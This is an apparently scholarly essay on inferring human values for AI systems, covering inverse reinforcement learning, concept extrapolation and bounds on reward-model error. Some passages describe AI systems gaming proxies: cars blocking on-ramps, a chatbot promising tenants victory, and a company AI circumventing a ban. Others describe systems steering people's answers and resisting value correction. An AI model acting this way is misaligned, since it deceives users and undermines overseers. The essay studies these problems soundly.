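An economist might reply that the trouble comes from allowing planners that make mistakes. If people are rational, the planner is known, and their choices should show what is good for them. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, answer with a deliberately absurd example. A woman picks cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice. Suppose that she cares about which options she had as well as which one she got, and write $u(x \mid \text{options})$ for how good it is for her to get $x$ from a given set of options. Her preferences could be

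$$u(\text{cake} \mid \text{cake or death}) > u(\text{death} \mid \text{cake or death})$$

$$u(\text{death} \mid \text{only death}) > u(\text{cake} \mid \text{only cake})$$

Suppose a person is perfectly rational and always chooses cake over death, but the best policy would be to impose death on her without asking. None of her choices can refute this, because the part about imposing death concerns only situations in which she has no choice. Asking her whether she would rather have cake or death imposed on her doesn't help, because the question gives her a choice again.

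Nobody believes this about anyone. Köszegi and Rabin use it to show that economists reject such conclusions by assuming that how good something is for you doesn't depend on whether you chose it, which choices can't confirm. The assumption is usually reasonable, but an AI system that acts for people relies on it constantly, because it makes choices they haven't made themselves. For example, someone who goes to the same seaside town every summer may still hate to find that an assistant has booked it for them.

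### When more environments help

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of four places whose rewards could be either 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second. An agent that plans perfectly would behave identically under both in any environment, so it doesn't matter which set an observer infers.

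Other ambiguity matters only when the environment changes. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square, *x*. The agent may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, that lies on a shortest route. Both explanations fit its behaviour in this maze but predict different behaviour in others. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent prefers *y* if reaching *x* takes at least 11 steps and reaching *y* takes at most 4. The experimenter now knows that *y* is rewarding and has some information about how its reward compares with that of *x*.

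If experimenters can design any environment they like, they can recover the whole reward function, apart from the harmless ambiguity. They first find the best place by having the agent choose between places in pairs, which halves the number of candidates each round, and they find the worst place in the same way. Then, for each remaining place, they let the agent either stay there or take a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent, they learn where that place's reward falls between the two. For a thousand places and a precision of one part in a thousand, this takes about 30 experiments, if each one reveals what the agent would do in every place.

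The result depends on the agent behaving optimally. Haoyang Cao and colleagues later showed that several environments also reduce the ambiguity for agents that choose with a known kind of noise, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In both cases the observer already knows the planner, but the smoker's planner is what is in dispute. If the price of cigarettes doubles and he keeps buying them, an observer who thinks he wants to smoke will conclude that he wants to very much, and one who thinks he wants to stop will conclude that the craving is very strong. Each observer can better estimate the strength of the desire or craving they assume, but neither can tell from his purchases which account is right.

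### When the model of human choice is slightly wrong

Perhaps a roughly correct planner would be enough. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose the best action, or that they choose noisily but favour better actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, examines how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when such an assumption is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

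They prove that for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards, an arbitrarily small error about behaviour can put the inferred reward function almost as far from the true one as the scale allows. This can happen when someone is close to indifferent. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, but an observer records 49.9% and so infers the reverse preference. The mistake does little harm in this example because the person barely cares which drink they get.

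Errors about how people weigh the future can be more serious. In these models, a discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. If entering a certain state brings a reward of 90 and leaving it one step later brings −100, the total is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 to someone with a discount factor of 0.9, so it has no effect on their behaviour. To someone with a discount factor of 0.91, it is worth −1. If both rewards were a thousand times larger, the total would still be 0 for the first person but −1,000 for the second. A reward function can therefore contain enormous rewards that cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Skalse and Abate prove that any error, however small, about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to can make the inferred reward function about as wrong as an unrelated one. Estimates of how much people discount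 the future vary quite widely.

In the standard model of noisy choice, the common error of misjudging the amount of noise is harmless. An observer who assumes twice the true amount infers rewards that are twice as large but in the same order.

These are also worst cases, since a single bad pair of reward functions can break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't among them. Experimental results are milder. According to Skalse and Abate's longer paper, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of choice can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. It is therefore worth building psychology into the model, though there is no proof that a nearly correct model of people gives a nearly correct account of their values.

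### Assumptions that people share

*Is my result wrong?* argues that the theorem is consistent with people's ability to read one another's wishes. You can watch someone, infer what they want, use that to predict what they do, and often have them confirm that you were right. Armstrong says this is possible because evolution has given people similar machinery for interpreting each other, and this machinery supplies the assumptions. *Humans interpreting humans* gives the example of somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face. Hardly anyone would conclude that this person is calm and simply likes punching people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such shared beliefs normative assumptions, and they hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

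Köszegi and Rabin show that one modest assumption can let an observer infer both a person's mistaken beliefs and their preferences from their choices. They imagine offering someone a bet on a fair coin that has just come up heads six times. If the person bets on tails and is right, they win a dollar with a probability of 0.45. If they bet on heads and are right, the probability is 0.55. Heads is the better bet, but the person picks tails. If we assume only that they want the dollar equally however the coin lands, they must believe that tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. Now suppose that after six heads the same person asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since they expect tails, they evidently prefer blueberries. An economist who denied the mistake and said that the person just enjoys betting on a change could not conclude anything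 about which berries they prefer.

The method also works on people's beliefs about themselves. A researcher can offer the smoker a small payment for correctly predicting whether he will be smoking next month. If he bets that he will have stopped, and he hasn't, he was probably wrong about himself, although he may have made the bet to give himself a reason to stop. But knowing that someone made a mistake doesn't always show what would be good for them. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic and then asks for it during labour. If she had failed to imagine the pain, her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. If she still endorsed her plan but lacked the self-control to follow it, her earlier choice is the better guide. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but Köszegi and Rabin think that economists can look for further predictions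 on which they differ, as they do with any rival theories.

Shared assumptions also have limits. In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong says that people's ability to read each other works well only in typical situations and varies somewhat between people and cultures. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer who builds a clickbait detector and collects examples for it by judging which articles people will click on without really wanting to read them. The detector contains those judgements, so Armstrong expects it to do badly on material unlike anything the programmer had in mind. When a commenter asked how Armstrong knew this, Armstrong replied with an analogy to chess programs and agreed that an experiment would be worth doing.

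### Speech, and looking inside the head

The smoker could say that he wants to stop. Köszegi and Rabin, like Dietrich and List, would accept such statements as evidence, along with brain activity. This is good advice, but speech is also behaviour, so what the man says is part of his policy. Taking "I want to stop" as a report of his wishes, rather than as politeness or an excuse, requires an assumption about when people mean what they say.

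One such assumption, which Shah considers in the discussion under the ambitious value learning post, is that people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. Shah thinks this is better than most alternatives but could still be wrong. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but some of them might have been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

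Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show what looking inside someone's head could add. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want Bob to win because she is in love with him, and have taken his confidence to mean that he has the tens. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs, and an observer who could read it would know what she wanted. To read it, the observer has to know which parts of Alice's thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour. Brain data therefore need interpreting too, although this may be easier than interpreting behaviour, because a theory of the brain has to explain much more than Alice's choices.

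### Does the theorem leave out what values are?

A commenter on *Is my result wrong?* objects that the mathematics attaches a quantity called "values" to a person without connecting it to anything observable, so no observation can reveal it. The commenter says a similar argument would prove that computers have no files, since a physicist could simulate every particle in a computer without mentioning files. We find files only because we have decided what counts as one, roughly whatever appears when you click on the file viewer. For values, the commenter suggests a similarly rough criterion, that what people do serves their values better than most other things they could have done.

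This works well as a reply to anyone who takes the theorem to show that people have no values, but it concedes what Armstrong and Mindermann set out to prove, since the suggested link is a normative assumption. The assumption is fairly weak. It excludes the reversing planner, because someone whose every act defeated their own aims would do worse than a person acting at random, but it doesn't settle the case of the smoker, who could serve his own values in almost everything he does and still fail at this one thing. Files are also easier because a user soon notices if a file viewer shows the wrong thing, whereas someone with a wrong assumption about the man's values can predict his behaviour perfectly for years.

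Armstrong sometimes draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* imagines a superintelligent AI that has all the world's video feeds and social science, predicts people perfectly, and concludes that they are fully rational. Armstrong writes that the AI "would not be wrong." The theorem shows only that behaviour couldn't prove the AI wrong. If preferences are real psychological states, as Dietrich and List hold, there may still be a fact about what the smoker wants.

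There may also be no fact, or only a partial one, about what a person values. The theorem's model gives every person a single true reward function, but Infante and colleagues doubt that people have complete underlying rankings of this kind. Commenters on Shah's post raise a related worry that the order in which someone hears two convincing moral arguments may affect which goals in life they end up with. Running a person through thousands of simulated lives might then produce a range of values, and the observer would have to decide which counted.

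### A rule for what counts as evidence

In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2020) raises a similar problem about machines by asking how a system could learn its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. Learning means adjusting something to reduce an error, and an error is a departure from some standard. If a system adjusts a goal to meet a further standard, then meeting that standard was its final goal all along.

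Petersen discusses a design that Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, developed from a proposal by Daniel Dewey. The system considers many possible utility functions, which are rules that score how good an outcome is, and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. "Right" means that the function satisfies a fixed value criterion that the designers have supplied. The system then scores an outcome by the weighted average

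$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_i P(U_i \text{ meets the criterion} \mid w) \times U_i(w)$$

where $w$ is the outcome and $U_i$ is one of the candidate functions. Bostrom's illustration of a criterion is to realise the values that he has described in a sealed envelope. The system can investigate what Bostrom probably wrote, and it will get better at guessing, but its goal never changes. In Bostrom's words, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal." Inverse reinforcement learning fits the same pattern, with a criterion such as doing what people would find most rewarding. Petersen adds that such a system would give some weight to what people say about themselves, but not treat it as final.

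The smoker's assistant needs a criterion too. If it goes by what he reliably does when nobody interferes, it might assign a 70% probability to his wanting to smoke, 20% to his smoking out of habit and 10% to his wanting to stop. Removing the cigarettes is worth −1, 0 and 1 in these three cases, so its expected value is −0.6, and the assistant leaves them where they are. If it goes by what he says when he is calm, the probabilities might be 15%, 15% and 70%. The expected value is then 0.55, so the assistant throws the cigarettes away. It has the same recordings in both cases. More recordings would make it more confident under either criterion, but they can't show which criterion to use, because it would need a further criterion to interpret them as evidence about that.

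Petersen is more hopeful. A system could start with a vague goal and make it more specific by seeking coherence, which means adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together as well as possible. A good friend of the smoker would do something similar, by asking which reading makes the most sense of everything else he does and says. But Petersen accepts that no agent can seek coherence purely for its own sake, and that it has to start with some goals. A designer who starts by trusting what the man says and one who starts by trusting what he buys could each reach a coherent account of him, but the first designer's assistant would book him into a clinic and the second's would order him more cigarettes.

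## Can values that were never expressed be inferred from those that were?

Even if designers have settled on a criterion and their system correctly interprets every choice a person makes, the system has evidence about only part of what that person cares about. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one, so no record of past behaviour shows this preference. Past behaviour also doesn't show what people would prefer when faced with a new technology or disaster that nobody has had a chance to react to.

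How much this matters depends on what the system can do. Spotify needs to predict only what people will enjoy hearing, and it does this well by finding patterns across its listeners. A system that could affect most of a person's life would need to predict accurately how that person would value far more outcomes. De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics can supply these predictions, because many personal situations have no close match in the population and unprecedented outcomes have no match at all. The second point is a little too strong, since a statistical model can relate a new outcome to old ones through features they share, although those features may not be the ones people care about.

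### Deriving one value from another

People predict each other's values all the time without having observed them. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens the cousin's health, which the cousin presumably values. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should reason in the same way. Many values are instrumental, which means that a person cares about one outcome because of its effect on another. Others are intrinsic, which means that the person cares about the outcome for its own sake. The value of an outcome $o$ is then

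$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its intrinsic value and the $x_i$ are other outcomes it affects. If $P$ stands for the person's own estimates of probability, the impact on an outcome $x$ works out as

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)\big] \times \big[V(x) - V(\text{not } x)\big]$$

De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 2%. The vaccine's impact is then (0.02 − 0.10) × (−100), or +8. If she also dislikes needles, with an intrinsic value of −3, the vaccine is worth +5 to her and she gets it. If she instead believes vaccines do nothing, both probabilities are 10% and the impact is 0, so the vaccine is worth −3 and she doesn't get it.

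This structure allows predictions that a list of past preferences doesn't. A system that had recorded only that Miriam values vaccination at +5 would have no basis for predicting how she would value a nasal-spray vaccine. The formula gives +8, because there is no needle. De Font-Reaulx also warns that inverse reinforcement learning could lead a system to infer from Miriam's trip to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. An assistant that relied on this inference might keep booking flu shots for her after she was immune, when another shot would be worth −3 to her.

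The formula should use Miriam's estimate of her risk if the vaccination simply happened, with everything that usually leads to it unchanged. This may differ from the risk among people who have had the vaccine, because if frail people have it more often, hearing that someone has had it suggests that they are frail and at higher risk. The terms in the sum also must not overlap. If the −100 for flu already includes a week's lost wages, listing the wages separately counts them twice.

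An observer can also infer values from actions, but less precisely. If Miriam gets the vaccine, an observer who knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes needles can work out that 8% of the harm of flu is more than 3, so flu is worth less than −37.5 to her. It could be worth −40 or −4,000, and the difference would matter to an assistant deciding whether to cancel her holiday during an outbreak.

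Some recent methods model a person's values separately instead of adding them into one reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each value its own function, which scores how well an option, such as a route, fits that value. But these scores don't show that a driver wants the quick route only to be home for dinner.

### What the formula cannot supply

Each chain of instrumental values has to end in something the person cares about for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who observed that a man will say he exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. A system has to learn these final values from evidence or assume that people share them. The scorpion case is easy because nearly everyone wants to be healthy. But De Font-Reaulx also lists the preservation of the tiger among the things people value. Someone who cares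 about tigers may expect nothing in return, so knowing everything about that person's health and income would not reveal that they care.

De Font-Reaulx therefore goes too far in rejecting the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. The argument does show that they are simpler than a list of every possible outcome. How much simpler depends on how many intrinsic values people have, which the paper does not estimate.

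It can also be impossible to tell intrinsic from instrumental value until circumstances change. Suppose that a bus driver's job is worth 10 to him. All 10 may come from his wages, or 6 may come from his wages and 4 from the work itself. He turns up every morning either way. If a machine takes over the route and he keeps his pay, he loses nothing in the first case and 4 in the second. As with the smoker, his behaviour fits more than one account of his values, and this causes trouble in the kind of new situation that the formula was supposed to handle.

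The numbers may not be stable either. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that people's brains do something like expected-value calculations, but these calculations could give different results at different times. The students who valued a mug more once they had it may have calculated its value both before and after getting it, and reached a higher figure the second time.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an assistant should go by what Miriam wants given her false belief, which makes the vaccine worth −3, or by what she would want if she knew the facts, which makes it worth +5. The formula gives both numbers, which differ because of one mistaken probability, but it doesn't determine which to act on. Other people can check a vaccine's effect, so the assistant should at least tell her the facts. Acting on the +5 without her agreement would mean vaccinating her after she had refused.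 Most people would mind that a great deal, and the +5 doesn't include it because it is the value of an ordinary vaccination.

### When the concepts stop applying

In Miriam's case, everyone knows what flu is, and the only question is how much she would mind it. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that rewards and planners can't be separated by observing behaviour, has also studied situations in which the concept itself stops working. He calls this model splintering, and it usually happens because features that used to occur together no longer do. If people's values depended on the concept, it becomes unclear how those values apply, which is called value splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the concept to the new situation.

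Extending a concept to a new case is sometimes trivial, since a car painted a new colour is still a car. But a concept can be extended in more than one way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong gives the example of temperature, which began as the difference between days that felt hot and days that felt cold. It has since been extended both to a quantity in physics and to the sensation that neuroscientists study.

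Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* describes happiness as a bundle of features. Smiling, certain brain chemicals, a feeling that life is good and saying "I am happy" in surveys usually go together, so people rarely have to ask which of them is happiness. But someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. If we only wanted to describe the world, we could give each odd case a new name, but deciding what counts as happiness matters more when happiness is a value. If designers decide that people who can't form new memories lack "true" happiness, a system that uses this definition may sacrifice those people's happiness to its other goals.

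The post then imagines an AI system that gets a reward of 1 whenever a person clicks a button to say that they were happy with a conversation. The system later learns to detect smiles and finds that almost everyone who clicked had also smiled. The reward could now be for clicks or for smiles, but there is no conflict yet, since whatever produces one produces the other. A conflict appears when some people smile and leave without clicking, and others are bored and click at random. Armstrong proposes measuring it by

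$$\sum_r f(r)\, m(r) \;-\; m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\, r\Big)$$

Here $r$ is a candidate reward function, and $f(r)$ is its weight, which is larger for candidates that are simple and fit the training data. For any reward function, $m$ is the highest expected score a policy could achieve on it. The first term adds up what the system could get by pursuing each candidate separately, and the second is the most it could get by pursuing the weighted mixture.

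Suppose that clicks and smiles each have a weight of one half. In the original conversations, one policy scores 1 on both, so both terms are 1 and the difference is 0. In a new setting, the best available policies might score 1 on clicks and 0 on smiles, 0 on clicks and 1 on smiles, or 0.6 on each. The first term is still 1, because clicks and smiles can each reach 1 under separate policies. The second falls to 0.6, the highest weighted score that any single policy achieves. The difference of 0.4 is a signal to act cautiously or ask for advice.

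The measure can detect only conflicts between candidates already on the list. If people both click and smile after hearing a comforting falsehood, both candidates favour the falsehood and the difference is 0.

Unlabelled examples can help to identify the features a label might refer to. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images that show one digit above another. If every image labelled "zero" has two zeros, a classifier could rely on the top one, the bottom one or any small curve in either. Given unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can narrow hundreds of possible features down to two useful ones, the top digit and the bottom digit. These images don't show which digit the label was meant to describe, so a person still has to choose.

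### A test in a video game

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. They then moved the coin and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a crude program that always moved right got it in 55.5%. The agent had learned to go right, and it picked up coins only when they were in its way.

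The team then let its own algorithm explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. With this single bit of feedback, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. Without it, the agent pursued an average of the two goals and got the coin in 65.4%. The paper presents CoinRun as solved, which seems overstated because the better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

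A simpler remedy is to improve the coverage of the training data. In the experiments that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes, agents that trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere. This is probably the better option where it is possible, but designers have to know in advance which feature to vary, which is still hard. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and found that salient features drive how agents' goals generalise, but wrote that the field still lacked a principled understanding of the process.

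### Armstrong's three components

In 2026, Armstrong proposed a research programme on value generalisation, the ability to extend people's values correctly to situations that neither they nor the AI system has seen before. First, the system has to recognise when a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values. Almost every situation is new in some way, so an assistant that stopped whenever something was new would be useless. Second, the system has to choose which features of the situation to base its judgement on. Third, it reaches a decision, then repeats the process to criticise and improve that decision, with help from people where they can give it.

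Armstrong illustrates the choice of features with an old story. Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. Anyone who sees the chicken agrees with Diogenes that it isn't human. Armstrong told a Claude model only that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken instead. The trial was informal, and the description left out what any onlooker would have seen, but real descriptions also leave things out, sometimes on purpose.

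The first component would be useful even without the others, because a system that reliably stopped when it should could hand those cases to a person. The later ones are harder for values than for facts. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force when they found better explanations, but a system meant to prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because its new model of the world doesn't include it. No experiment can check whether a new definition of suffering is the right one. Armstrong expects the research to make AI systems more capable in general, which is a risk. He also accepts that the only way to find out whether these problems have a common solution is to try.

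### Cases that people have no answer to

Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, raised a problem with inferring unexpressed values at all. The Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, gets longer almost every day, so almost every day is new in at least that respect. Someone may always want a high bank balance, or may want one only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Both preferences fit everything the person has done so far. Armstrong replied that a real reversal should leave some trace in what the person says or does, and that a system should ignore reversals for which there is no evidence. That rule is sensible, but it is one more normative assumption.

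For milder disagreements, Armstrong suggests a compromise between the candidates, but calls the method a placeholder. Suppose a system has ten units of effort to divide between liberty and relief from pain. One candidate weights them 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60. If every unit counts the same, the first candidate puts all ten into liberty and the second puts all ten into relief from pain. If each extra unit counts for less, as on a logarithmic scale, the first puts six into liberty and four into relief from pain, the second does the reverse, and most people could accept either. No such compromise is possible between exact opposites, as in Filan's example, because every gain according to one candidate is an equal loss according to the other.

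Some cases may have no answer because people's values don't contain one. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, mentions a Croatian who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These commitments were compatible then, but within a few years communist rule had ended, Yugoslavia was breaking up and Croatia was at war with the Yugoslav army. The person's words and actions in 1985 need not have settled which side to take in 1991.

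*Beyond the human training distribution* describes a stranger case. An AI system that runs a company starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as companions and assistants. The government bans further production and the company closes, leaving its shareholders with the only bears in existence, as the system planned from the start. The bears are good listeners and raise their owners' status. Armstrong designed the case to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous, and thinks people may accept the bears if they first compare them to pets, but may object if they first compare them to servants.

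A system can ask people about a preference they haven't expressed, but if they don't have one yet, the question may create it. A system that could predict their answer to each wording could then determine the answer by choosing the wording. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests teaching the system to avoid questions that people have labelled as manipulative, but accepts that a powerful enough system could influence those labels too. From then on, the system would have to extrapolate by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution, though that may not be enough.

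Armstrong defends extrapolation by arguing that human value has no "true essence" to miss, so an extrapolation only has to be adequate. People have extrapolated adequately before, for instance from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. That looks like a success, although we are judging it by the values it helped to produce. Sometimes we can also avoid the question, as a company that never makes the bears doesn't need to know whether making them is wrong.

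### Arguments against the values people already have

An argument can also call a value into question, without any change in the world. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, people are not justified in some of their values, because natural selection shaped those values for reasons unrelated to whether they were correct. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that learning how evolution shaped some of our values undermines our justification for them in the same way.

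Some of these arguments target particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the habit of ranking humans above other animals, and others target morality as a whole. Philosophers disagree about whether any of them succeed. Dale and Saad leave that question open and ask what an AI system should do when it comes across such an argument.

De Font-Reaulx's formula has no rule for revising the intrinsic value $r$. When Miriam learns that vaccines work, she changes a probability. But if someone who wants revenge learns that the desire evolved because it deterred rivals, their estimate of what revenge would achieve may stay the same. The evolutionary explanation challenges $r$ instead.

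An evolved desire for revenge is still a desire for revenge, but Dale and Saad point out that people may also want their values to take account of the best available evidence, including evidence about where those values came from. An accurate model of such people would have to include their willingness to change, so it couldn't ignore arguments about where their values came from. It would also have to do more than predict which arguments would persuade them, because bad arguments persuade people too.

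More training data would probably not settle which arguments a system should follow. Experts disagree, often express themselves imprecisely, and have produced too few examples to train a large model. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on the reactions of ordinary raters, who have no training in the subject. A system could also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. If it learns to discount prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts, it might discount people's attachment to their friends and family for the same reason. Hiding the arguments would not help for long, because a capable system could find or reconstruct them after release, and might take the concealment as a sign that they were sound.

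Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for a system to change its values too little than too much. One bad revision could make almost any powerful system dangerous, and even responding correctly to every debunking argument would not guarantee that a system is safe. They want such systems to keep their values by default and to let people correct them later.

This seems right for powerful systems, but if the argument against ranking humans so far above other animals is sound, the delay harms animals. The policy also depends on people still being able to make corrections. Dale and Saad admit this may be difficult, because many values give a system reason to resist having those values changed.

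Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a test they suggest, three copies of GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters would give them fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that premature death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If the decision to kill must be unanimous, the parliament passes the test as long as one member votes against it.

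The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If a bad argument has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of the three, it fools all of them once in a thousand times, but if they share the same weakness, it fools all of them once in ten. Three copies of one model with different instructions may well share many weaknesses. Dale and Saad describe the approach as a conjecture that needs experiments. They also note that it relies on inaction being safe, which isn't true for a system driving a car on a highway.

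## How large can the error become when a system optimises a learned value model?

Some new cases come from outside the system, such as new technologies and new arguments. Optimising the value model also produces new cases, and it favours those that the model overrates.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about tenancy disputes, and 1% of its answers promise the tenant victory in court. On a scale from 0 to 1, the true score of these answers is 0.3, but the reward model scores them 0.8. It correctly scores every other answer 0.5. The error hardly matters across the chatbot's usual answers, where the average learned score is 0.503 and the average true score is 0.498.

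One simple way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If n is 160, there is an 80% chance that at least one answer is a promise, and a promise always scores highest. The average learned score rises to 0.74 and the average true score falls to 0.34, even though the questions, the chatbot and the reward model haven't changed. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy makes promises in 17% of its answers, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it makes them in 80%.

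### A limit on the error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far the two averages can separate in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

$$|\text{average learned score} - \text{average true score}| \;\le\; C \times \text{training error}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

The training error is the square root of the model's average squared error across the training cases. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the training data. Each answer has a ratio, which is the policy's probability of giving it divided by its probability in the training data. The divergence is the average of this ratio over the answers the policy gives, minus 1. If the policy's answers have the same distribution as the training data, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is 0 and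 $C$ is 1.

In the tenancy example, 1% of the training answers make promises. The reward model overrates these by 0.5 and scores the rest exactly, so the training error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5^2} = 0.05$. When the policy makes promises 80% of the time, they are 80 times as common as in training, and other answers are about 0.2 times as common. The average ratio is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 64, so $C$, its square root, is about 8.0 and the bound is about 0.40. The actual error is 0.8 × 0.5, also 0.40. For the policy that makes promises 17% of the time, $C$ is 1.9, the bound is 0.09 and the actual error is 0.08.

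The bound is close to the actual error here because all the model's error is in the answers the policy moved towards. If the model had instead overrated every answer by 0.05, the training error and the bound would not change, but the actual error would be only 0.05. The bound describes a worst case, and optimisation tends to push a policy towards that case.

A smaller training error doesn't necessarily help. Suppose promises made up only one in 10,000 of the training answers. The training error would be 0.005, ten times smaller, and a test on a thousand ordinary answers would probably include no promises. But for a policy that makes promises 80% of the time, $C$ would now be 80, and both the bound and the actual error would still be 0.40. If promises had never occurred in training, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would place no limit on the error, so Tang and colleagues have to assume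 that $C$ is finite.

Users may also ask different questions from the ones in the training data. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of two numbers, one measuring the shift in prompts and the other measuring the policy's largest shift on any prompt. If tenancy questions make up 5% of the training prompts and 20% of users' questions, the first number is about 1.2. If the second is 8.0, $C$ is at most about 9.7. Developers can reduce the first number by collecting comparisons on the questions users ask, and the second by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers.

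A better method of choosing answers can't remove the dependence on coverage. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares a method's answers with those of a better policy, and uses $C$ to measure how far that policy is from the starting model. It proves that for any method and any $C$ of at least 4 that the starting model allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the better policy by at least $C/4$ times the reward model's error. If $C$ is 8 and the error is 0.05, the shortfall in that case is at least 0.10.

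To calculate the bound, a developer needs the training error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues note usually can't be determined from comparison labels. The developer could instead use the error in predicting raters' judgements. But if the raters also gave the promises 0.8, that error and the bound would both be 0, while the policy's scores would still be 0.40 too high. The developer could therefore use this version to bound extrapolation error, but not to detect a link failure.

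### A proxy that works until something optimises it

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with their goal under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, because among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the highway on-ramps. The cars already on the highway then move freely, which raises the average, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

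Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation of $r$ with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that nobody would choose, such as one that rewards the opposite of the goal, but still allows a proxy to be wildly wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches. Joar Skalse and colleagues had earlier tried to define an unhackable proxy, and found that essentially only the true reward itself, rescaled, would qualify.

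Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true reward a policy gains over the base policy. It measures each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy:

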